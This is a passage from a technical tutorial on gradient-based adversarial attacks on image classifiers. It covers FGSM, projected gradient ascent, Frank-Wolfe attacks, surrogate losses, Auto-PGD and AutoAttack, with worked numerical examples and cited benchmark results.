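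Curvature can also help the attacker, since a loss that bends upwards rises faster than its linear approximation. Many networks, strictly speaking, have no curvature because they are made of linear pieces. Their gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the boundaries, so the gradient at the starting point can still be inaccurate for a long step that crosses many pieces.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the problem with γ, the largest gap between the true loss and its linear approximation within the budget. FGSM maximises the approximation, which is off by at most γ, so the loss it reaches can be at most 2γ below the true maximum. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, γ was around 0.1 for networks trained against attacks of four or more steps, but around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps. An error of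 10 is more than four times the loss that guarantees misclassification on CIFAR-10, which makes the linear prediction useless. The true values of γ may be higher, because Qin and colleagues searched for the largest gap by gradient ascent, which can miss it.

The clearest cases of overshooting come from networks trained on FGSM examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data. Meanwhile, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under an attack with many steps fell from 40.1% to zero. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that after this kind of collapse, steps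 of 20% and 60% of the usual FGSM length fooled networks more often than the full step. The adversarial examples therefore lay along the line that FGSM follows, and the full step passed over them.

Models trained in the standard way show a milder version of this effect. When Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the least likely class, an ImageNet model's accuracy was 27.2% at a budget of eight grey levels but 29.5% at sixteen. Every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the longer step must have missed adversarial examples that the shorter step found.

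Overshooting probably doesn't fully explain FGSM's weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a standardly trained CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, which kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After further training on adversarial examples flattened its loss, the network kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under the 20-step attack. The smaller gap supports their view that curvature causes the weakness, but it doesn't show whether the first network's step was too long or pointed in the wrong direction.

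Direction also seems to matter. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that taking a small random step before computing the gradient made a one-step attack stronger on every ImageNet model tested, including those without adversarial training. The gradient at the original image therefore seems to be a poor guide even to nearby images.

An attack can land in a corner of the ℓ∞ ball and still be effective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained some CIFAR-10 networks against a ten-step attack and others against the same attack with each result moved to a corner. Both groups were about equally robust, at 50.5% and 50.6%. The corners evidently include damaging images, but following a single gradient often leads to the wrong corner, and finding a better one requires recomputing the gradient along the way.

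## Taking many steps: projected gradient ascent

FGSM chooses the whole change from the gradient at the original image. An attacker can instead take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new image, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, called this the basic iterative method. It applies FGSM many times with a small step size α and clips the image back to the budget after each step:

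x₀ = x, then xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)))

The attack changed each pixel value by one grey level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget in grey levels, so a budget of 8 gave 10 steps and a budget of 16 gave 20. This heuristic allowed enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments take too long.

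Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with the basic iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using an Inception v3 network with standard training. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, two grey levels, but accuracy then fell little further until the budget passed 32. The basic iterative method was the stronger attack at budgets below 48 and stopped improving above that.

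In 2017, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this attack is essentially projected gradient descent on the negative loss, a standard method for optimising within limits. They also started it from a random point in the allowed set instead of from the original image. The first version of their paper called the attack FGSMᵏ, where k is the number of steps, and credited it to Kurakin and colleagues.

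### An example with two pixel values

Suppose that the loss depends on the changes a and b to two pixel values:

L = a + b(0.3 − 10a)

Each change can be at most 0.1 in either direction, and the label flips when the loss exceeds 0.10. The gradient is (1 − 10b, 0.3 − 10a). At the original image, where a and b are both zero, it equals (1, 0.3), so FGSM raises both values by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.13, which would flip the label, but the actual loss is 0.03, so the attack fails.

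The two changes interfere with each other. Raising b increases the loss only while a is below 0.03, and FGSM raises a far above that. The attacker has to change direction rather than just take a shorter step, because moving both values by t gives a loss of 1.3t − 10t², which never exceeds about 0.042.

Steps of 0.04 along the sign of the gradient, with a fresh gradient each time, lead to a different corner:

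| Step | Gradient before the step | New values of a and b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.3) | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.036 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.1) | (0.08, 0) | 0.080 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.04) | 0.128 |
| 4 | (1.4, −0.7) | (0.1, −0.08) | 0.156 |
| 5 | (1.8, −0.7) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.170 |

After the first step the gradient for b is negative, so the second step takes b back to zero. The third step would move a to 0.12, but clipping returns it to 0.1. The loss is now 0.128 and the label flips. Two more steps reach the highest loss in the allowed set. A tester who stopped after two steps would have recorded this image as robust.

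### The algorithm

For one image, the full procedure is:

```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, K steps, R runs

best ← x
if the model misclassifies x: return x
repeat R times:
    δ ← random change within the budget
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · s(g)
        δ ← projection of δ onto the budget
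        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
        if the model misclassifies x + δ: return x + δ
        if L(θ, x + δ, y) > L(θ, best, y): best ← x + δ
return best
```

The function s turns the gradient g into a step of length 1. It is sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget and g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget. The steepest ℓ1 step changes very few values, which Croce and Hein say works badly when the attack has few steps. They instead choose a larger set of values with the largest gradient entries and move them by equal amounts.

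Textbook projected gradient descent adds a multiple of the raw gradient, without applying such a function. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* why this works poorly for attacks. The gradient tends to be small near the original image, so the attacker needs a large multiplier to change the image appreciably. That multiplier then moves the image far outside the budget, and the projection leaves it more or less stuck at the edge.

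The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is small when the model is confident in the correct class. If the model gives that class a probability of 0.9999, the derivative of the loss with respect to any logit is at most 0.0001 in magnitude, and the input gradient shrinks in proportion. Normalising the step makes its size independent of the model's confidence.

### Returning to the allowed set

The projection of a point is the nearest permitted point. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, measure "nearest" by straight-line distance even though their budget is in ℓ∞, and the usual projections for the other two norms do the same. Suppose a step has produced the change (5, −3, 1), in grey levels, and the budget is 4:

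| Norm | Rule | Projected change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Clip each change to between −4 and 4 | (4, −3, 1) |
| ℓ2 | If the length exceeds 4, multiply every change by 4 and divide by the length | (3.4, −2.0, 0.7) |
| ℓ1 | Move every change towards zero by the same amount λ, stopping at zero | (3, −1, 0) |

The ℓ1 rule, known as soft-thresholding, uses the λ that brings the total to exactly ε. We find λ by sorting the changes by magnitude. If only the k largest remain non-zero, λ must be the sum of their magnitudes minus ε, divided by k. The correct k is the largest one for which the k-th magnitude exceeds λ. Here k = 2 is correct because it gives λ = (5 + 3 − 4)/2 = 2, which is less than the second magnitude, 3. With k = 3, λ would be 1.67, which is more than the third magnitude, 1. For d pixel values, the sorting takes time proportional to d log d.

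The image must also stay within the pixel range. For an ℓ∞ budget both limits apply to each value separately, so Kurakin and colleagues enforce them in one formula, here with x′ for the image after the step:

min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

For ℓ2 and ℓ1, clipping to the pixel range after the projection always gives a permitted image, because clipping can only move a value back towards the original, but the result may not be the nearest permitted image. For example, with two pixel values of 0.9 and 0.5, an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 and a proposed change of (0.6, 0.4), soft-thresholding gives (0.3, 0.1). The first value can rise only to 1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0.1) and leaves half the budget unused. The nearest permitted change is (0.1, 0.3), which uses the whole budget.

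Croce and Hein show how to compute the exact projection in the same d log d time. The two earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD had both used the approximation, which prevents the attack from reaching part of the allowed set. The exact projection improved nearly every attack they tried, on 1,000 test images and two CIFAR-10 models. They expect the problem to be worst for ℓ1 because the usual ℓ1 budget is so large.

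### Choosing the settings

Mądry and colleagues set the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, at least for their tests at varying budgets. A random start can put a pixel value at one end of its permitted interval when the best value is at the other end, 2ε away. The steps add up to 2.5ε, so the attack can cross the whole interval and still move some distance along the boundary. At a budget of 8/255, each step would be two grey levels with ten steps, or a fifth of a level with a hundred. The default settings of the software library torchattacks match the rule, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.

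Other settings in the same paper don't follow it. The 40-step MNIST attack moved pixels by 0.01 per step, or 0.4 in total, which is less than the 0.6 width of the permitted interval at a budget of 0.3. The attack used to train the CIFAR-10 network took seven steps of two grey levels, or 14 in total, in an interval 16 wide. The basic iterative method needs less movement to reach either end of the interval because it starts in the middle.

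If the highest loss lies inside the allowed set rather than at its edge, sign steps of a fixed size also jump back and forth across it and never settle. Shrinking the steps during the run helps. A badly chosen step size can make a weak model look robust, and Gowal and colleagues found that the popular constant step of ε/10 was never the best for any model they had tested over a year.

Taking more steps lets the attack follow curves in the loss surface, but the loss eventually levels off in each run. The attacker then gains more by restarting from a different point. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings with a single run, then adding as many restarts as the available compute allows.

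A restart is pointless without a random start, because a deterministic attack follows the same path from the same point every time. For ℓ∞, the usual method changes each value by a random amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper describing the library, gives the formula for the randomised one-step attack from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. That attack moves every value up or down at random by α, then takes a step of the remaining ε − α along the sign of the gradient at the new point.

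Random starts can also make a single run worse. In the two-variable example, the run from zero succeeds, but a run from a = −0.1 and b = 0.08 gets stuck. The gradient at that start is (0.2, 1.3), and a step of 0.04 leads to (−0.06, 0.1) after clipping. There the gradient is (0, 0.9), so a does not change, and b is already at its limit. The attack stays at this point, with a loss of 0.03, however many steps follow. About 15% of uniformly random starts get stuck like this. Two independent runs would both get stuck about 2% of the time, and three about 0.3%.

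Software libraries differ in their default settings for PGD. Torchattacks starts at a random point by default. The documentation for the robustness library, from Mądry's group, lists both random starts and restarts as off by default.

By default, robustness also returns the point with the highest loss found during a run rather than the last one, which helps because the loss can fall again after an overlong step. But the point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly, even when the attack has already passed a misclassified one. Suppose that at one point the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, for a loss of 0.80. At another, it gives the correct class 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, for a loss of 1.20. The second point has the higher loss, but only the first is an adversarial example. The attack should therefore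 keep any misclassified point it passes, as the procedure above does, and use the loss only to rank points that are still classified correctly.

### What the attack costs

Almost all of the attack's computation goes into gradients, one for each step of each run. Checking the predicted label adds little, because the forward pass for the next gradient already produces it. Only the last point of each run needs an extra forward pass.

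Some of the best evidence for the effect of the extra gradients comes from two networks that Mądry and colleagues made more robust through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated anew as the network learns. The MNIST figures below are from their paper, and the CIFAR-10 figures are from MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), a public contest to attack the group's network.

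| Network and budget | Attack | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 55.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, 1 run | 20 | 47.04% |
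| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs | 200 | 45.21% |

On CIFAR-10, using 20 gradients instead of FGSM's one lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and the next 180 lowered it by only 1.8 more. On MNIST, by contrast, going from one gradient to 40 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and going from 40 to 2,000 lowered it by another 3.9.

Ten runs of 20 steps on the full CIFAR-10 test set would take two million gradients, but the attacker can drop each image as soon as the model misclassifies it. This saves a lot of computation on a standardly trained model. If the first run leaves 1% of the images correctly classified, nine further runs on those images add less than a tenth to the number of gradients.

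### Frank-Wolfe attacks

An attacker can also avoid the projection altogether, using an optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Each step solves the same linear problem as FGSM: it finds the permitted change v at which the linear approximation of the loss is highest. It then moves part of the way there:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1

The new δ is a weighted average of two changes within the budget, so it is within the budget too. Chen and colleagues note that images still need clipping to the pixel range, and that a single step with γ = 1 is FGSM. In the two-variable example with γ = 0.4, δ is (0.04, 0.04), then (0.064, −0.016), then (0.078, −0.050). The loss at the last point is 0.102, so the label flips at the third step, as it did with PGD, but this attack doesn't use the full budget on either value.

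Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. They attacked 250 ImageNet images on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. PGD and their Frank-Wolfe attack both succeeded on every image. On average, PGD took 8.7 steps and ended with changes of 0.049, close to the limit, while the Frank-Wolfe attack took 4.8 steps and ended with changes of 0.019. The smaller changes could help an attacker avoid notice, but they don't affect robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The lower step count may not be due to Frank-Wolfe, because the attack also used momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones. Another attack, which added momentum to the basic iterative method, took 5.0 steps.

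Skipping the projection should help most for ℓ1, where the projection involves sorting. According to *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021), a survey of the method, the computation needed for the linear problem grows only in proportion to the number of pixel values. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, report that ten Frank-Wolfe steps took about a hundredth of the time of ten PGD steps on a CIFAR-10 network. But in the same test, one FGSM step, which needs no ℓ1 projection, took 120 times as long as one Frank-Wolfe step, so something other than the projection must explain most of the gap. On a larger network, a vision transformer, five steps took about two seconds with either Frank-Wolfe or PGD.

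Their accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The largest ℓ1 budget was 64/255, about a fiftieth of the usual 12. At that budget, the Frank-Wolfe attack lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%, while PGD lowered it only to 94.19%. PGD spread the budget over an average of 2,957 of the 3,072 input values, while Frank-Wolfe changed fewer than three. The difference in accuracy probably has more to do with the choice of step than with projection. PGD remains the usual choice, and for ℓ∞, where projecting means clipping, avoiding projection with Frank-Wolfe saves little computation.

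### What the loss looks like inside the allowed set

The loss has many peaks, so gradient ascent could stop at a low one and miss much higher ones nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested how often this happens. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they first ran PGD 20 times from random starts around the same image and recorded the loss at each step. The loss rose in much the same way every time and levelled off quickly.

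They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starts until the loss stopped rising. They did this for a standardly trained network and an adversarially trained one. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower losses than the standardly trained ones.

The runs reached more than one peak. The distances between their end points were close to the distance expected between two random points in the allowed set. For a CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 8/255, that distance is about 1.42 in ℓ2, while the farthest corner of the set is only 1.74 from the original image. The changes that different runs made to the image were also nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above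 its value at a random point.

Some of the successful changes δ pointed against the gradient g at the original image, so g·δ was negative. FGSM's linear approximation predicts that such a change lowers the loss, so a single FGSM step of any length could not have found it.

Ten images are a small sample, and every run used the same method with the same kind of start. The runs would miss peaks that can be reached from only a few starting points. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated peaks with a much higher loss may exist, but argue that if projected gradient ascent doesn't find them from 100,000 starts, other methods that follow gradients will also have trouble finding them.

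Runs that reach similar losses can still produce different labels when those losses are near the point where the label changes. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, 20 runs of 100 steps found adversarial examples for 2.5% of the digits that a single run had missed. Networks with standard training reach much higher losses, so a single run should usually be enough to tell whether the attack can change an image's label.

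### Whether any first-order attack is stronger

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". Researchers call such attacks first-order because they use only first derivatives. If the conjecture is true, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

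PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, even when the model is linear. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input value and three classes. Moving the value one way makes the model choose a wrong class, while moving it the other way brings another wrong class's score closer to the correct class's score but never above it. The loss rises in both directions, so the starting point determines the outcome. A run from a random start fails half the time, so the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is 75%.

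They repeated this with a million random three-class linear models of the same kind. Two runs of PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which an adversarial example existed, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could be reached. Attacking each wrong class in turn, which amounts to changing the loss, succeeded on every input that had an adversarial example.

Theory gives only partial guarantees for neural networks. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework* proves that, if the loss is smooth enough, its attack approaches a point where the gradient offers no further improvement, but the loss may be higher elsewhere. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) analyses the convergence of PGD itself, assuming a squared loss instead of cross-entropy, an ℓ2 budget, and a wide enough network. The budget must also stay below a limit that shrinks slowly as the network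 gets wider.

The longest practical test is MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), which accepted attacks on one adversarially trained network until 2022. One run of 100-step PGD lowered the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 runs lowered it to 89.62%. The best submitted attack, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%, so it fooled the network on at least 162 digits, out of 10,000, that had withstood all 5,000 PGD steps. On the CIFAR-10 network, ten ordinary runs lowered accuracy to 45.21%, while Gowal and colleagues lowered it to 44.03% by targeting each wrong class separately.

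These gaps are small and partly due to tuning rather than a better kind of attack. Gowal and colleagues report that ordinary PGD with well-chosen settings lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21%, below every entry on the leaderboard at the time. On these two networks, at the ℓ∞ budgets used in training, the conjecture has held up fairly well for carefully tuned PGD with many restarts, but less well for PGD with default settings.

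Uniform random starts may be part of the problem. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) chose starting points that pushed the network's logits in varied directions, instead of spreading the points evenly over the allowed set. Attacks from these points lowered the accuracy of several recent defences by 1–17%. These attacks still used only gradients, so similar results from many uniform starts don't show that no first-order attack would do better.

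The broader hope that resistance to PGD implies resistance to a wide range of attacks failed on the same MNIST network when the norm changed. PGD found no adversarial examples even under an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change what some digits appear to be. An attack that used only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much more vulnerable. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only attackers who follow gradients. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to threshold its input pixels, which left PGD without a useful gradient.

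## Choosing the loss and automating the search

Projected gradient ascent maximises a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of misclassification. Robust accuracy depends on how many images the attack gets misclassified, but an attack can raise the loss a lot without causing an error. Cross-entropy is the usual surrogate, though others follow errors more closely. Newer attacks also set the step size automatically, so the result depends less on the tester's skill.

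### A higher loss without an error

The photograph from the earlier example has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship. An attacker might have a choice of two changes within the budget. Change A gives logits of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and change B gives 1.2, 1.5 and −2.0. Cross-entropy is 1.03 after change A and 0.87 after change B, so an attacker who maximises it chooses A. But only change B turns the label into "dog". Change A leaves it as "cat" because the lost probability is spread over dog and ship, and neither overtakes cat.

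A correctly classified CIFAR-10 image can have a loss of almost ln 10, or 2.30. With K classes the limit is ln K, which is 1.10 for the three classes here and 6.91 for ImageNet.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to a difference between training and attacking. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising it is safe in training because the error has to stay below the bound, but an attacker who raises the bound has no guarantee that the error will rise too.

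One proposal is for the attacker to maximise z_j − z_y, where z_y is the correct class's logit and z_j is the logit of a wrong class j. If the largest value over all wrong classes and all permitted changes to the image is positive, the change that reaches it is an adversarial example; otherwise none exists. The attacker can split this problem into one smooth search per wrong class and keep the best result. The attacker and the defender then optimise different functions, so their contest is no longer zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

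The equivalence is exact, but it assumes that each search finds the true maximum, which gradient ascent on a deep network doesn't guarantee. The flaw in cross-entropy also matters only while the loss stays below ln K, since a higher loss always means the image is misclassified. So the choice of loss should matter most for models whose loss stays low under attack, mainly those trained to resist it.

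Averaging the loss over many images discards more information. If ten images each have a loss of 0.44, all ten are classified correctly. If nine have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3.5, the average is still 0.44, but one image is misclassified.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, looked for this effect by recording every step of PGD on three small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. One network had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. During a 20-step attack, the average losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose similarly, to 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

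This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule measured the losses at a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The result therefore shows that the average loss at one budget poorly predicts accuracy at another, but not that networks with similar losses differ greatly in robustness at the same budget. Recording the step at which each image was first misclassified separated the three networks more clearly, which is less surprising because this measure counts errors directly.

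### Three surrogate losses

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compare three losses, each of which the attacker tries to raise. Write z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ for the three highest logits in descending order:

- cross-entropy: −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- Carlini-Wagner loss: (highest wrong logit) − z_y
- difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): ((highest wrong logit) − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

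The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so the Carlini-Wagner loss is the margin with its sign reversed. Both it and DLR are positive exactly when the image is misclassified. For the cat photograph, the three losses come to:

| Image | Logits | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, −1 | 0.35 | −1.0 | −0.33 |
| Change A, still "cat" | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.03 | −0.1 | −1.00 |
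| Change B, now "dog" | 1.2, 1.5, −2.0 | 0.87 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Original, logits multiplied by 10 | 20, 10, −10 | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.33 |

Both alternatives rank change B highest. DLR ranks change A below the original image because it is higher when one wrong class's score approaches that of the correct class while the third class's score stays lower.

The last row shows the effect of scaling the logits. Multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes the predicted label, so it makes the model no more or less robust. DLR stays the same because the factor cancels. The Carlini-Wagner loss grows tenfold, but its gradient keeps the same direction, so a sign step is unaffected. Cross-entropy falls almost to zero, and with large enough logits its gradient rounds to zero, which can stop the attack.

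Scaling the logits also changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient, which weights each wrong class by its probability. In the original photograph, the attack pushes 7.4 times as hard on the score for dog as on the score for ship. With the logits divided by ten, it pushes only 1.2 times as hard, so much of the push is on ship, which is unlikely to become the top class. With the logits multiplied by ten, it pushes almost entirely on dog. The same attack can therefore produce different perturbed images for two models that label every image identically.

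### Aiming at every wrong class

The Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses still compare the correct class with whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and that class may be unable to overtake the correct class anywhere in the allowed set. A targeted run fixes a wrong class t and increases z_t − z_y, or a scaled version of it. A multi-targeted attack makes one such run for each of several wrong classes and counts any misclassification as a success.

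Targeting each wrong class in a separate run succeeded on every vulnerable input in the linear models of Gowal and colleagues. This is practical for the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 but takes a lot of compute for the 999 of ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore target only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

One comparison used DLR for both nine targeted runs and five untargeted runs from random starts. The targeted attack was nearly always stronger on models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it lowered robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 defence from 48.41% to 35.93%. But the untargeted attack did slightly better on six of nine MNIST models. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack because nine runs use more computation than five, but extra restarts seldom lower accuracy by twelve points.

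Robey and colleagues tested their multi-targeted attack, BETA, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models. It took 30 steps per class with a standard optimiser, and its robust accuracies were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a test described below that needs much more computation. A targeted attack with automatic step sizes, also limited to 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models. This suggests that BETA's strength came mostly from targeting each class in turn and very little from the choice of optimiser.

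### Auto-PGD

PGD needs large steps to explore the allowed set and small steps to close in on a maximum, but a fixed step size has to do both. Ordinary PGD also doesn't adjust for how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to adjust the step size based on both, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps.

The attack starts with a step size η of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted interval to the other. After a plain first step, each later one has two parts, where P is the projection onto the allowed set and s(g) is the normalised gradient:

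z = P(xₖ + η · s(g))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second goes three-quarters of the way to the resulting point and adds a quarter of the previous movement. This momentum reduces the oscillation that large steps cause.

Suppose the budget is eight grey levels and the gradient for one pixel value is positive at first. The first step raises the value by 16 levels, and projection brings the change back to 8. If the gradient then turns negative, an ordinary step would move the change to −8. With momentum, the change becomes 8 − 12 + 2 = −2. If the gradient stays negative, the next step brings the change to −8.

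At certain checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
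2. The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, the attack halves the step size η unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss found so far and continues from there. At a budget of 8/255, η starts at 16 grey levels and would end at a sixteenth of a level if every checkpoint halved it.

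A longer Auto-PGD run spends more steps exploring before its first checkpoint, so stopping a 1,000-step run after 100 steps isn't the same as choosing a 100-step run. In the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three fixed step sizes, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. The average robust accuracies allow a comparison between changing the loss and changing the search:

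| Loss | PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner or DLR loss lowered average accuracy by at least four percentage points, while automating the step size lowered it by only one or two. On individual models, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For models trained for ℓ2 robustness, all three losses gave nearly the same results.

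### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

| Part | What it does | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Raises the ordinary loss | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD on targeted DLR | Raises one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
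| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the model's scores | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The targeted form of DLR divides z_t − z_y by the highest logit, z₍₁₎, minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. With the ordinary denominator, the loss could be constant when the target is the third-ranked class, and its gradient would be zero.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts. Croce and Hein call this a worst-case evaluation, and the combined accuracy can be lower than that of any single part, because different attacks succeed on different images. The table gives the robust accuracies for the two networks of Mądry and colleagues and for a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang:

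| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result, and the combined result is almost the same as the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues reached with a multi-targeted attack. On the MNIST network, Square Attack is the strongest of the attacks even though it never computes a gradient. On the third network, running only the first attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by more than 40 points. Across all the deterministic models in the study, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of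 the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

The attack needs a different version for models that behave randomly. At each step, this version averages 20 gradients computed at the same image. It leaves out FAB, whose results lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version as its main test of a network with a random internal starting state. It also uses PGD with 10 to 100 steps and five restarts as an additional check.

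The amount of computation AutoAttack needs depends heavily on the model, because it runs its attacks in order and can skip images it has already broken. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted each forward pass and each backward pass as one. Under ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack averaged fewer than 200 passes per image on models whose accuracy fell to zero, but more than 6,000 on the most robust models. Since 100 steps of APGD take about 200 passes, the first attack evidently broke nearly all the images on the weakest models.

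### Looking for the smallest successful change

FAB belongs to a family of attacks that minimise ‖δ‖ instead of fixing a budget for it. The perturbed image must be misclassified and stay within the pixel range. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem in 2013, and *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the main methods.

DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. To first order, the ℓ2 distance is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the length of that gap's gradient. Suppose the cat photograph has a gap to dog of 1 with a gradient of length 4, and a gap to ship of 3 with a gradient of length 20. The estimated distances are 0.25 and 0.15, so DeepFool steps towards the boundary with ship, even though dog has the higher logit. DeepFool is fast, but it doesn't enforce the pixel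 range, and it stops at the first success without trying to shrink the change.

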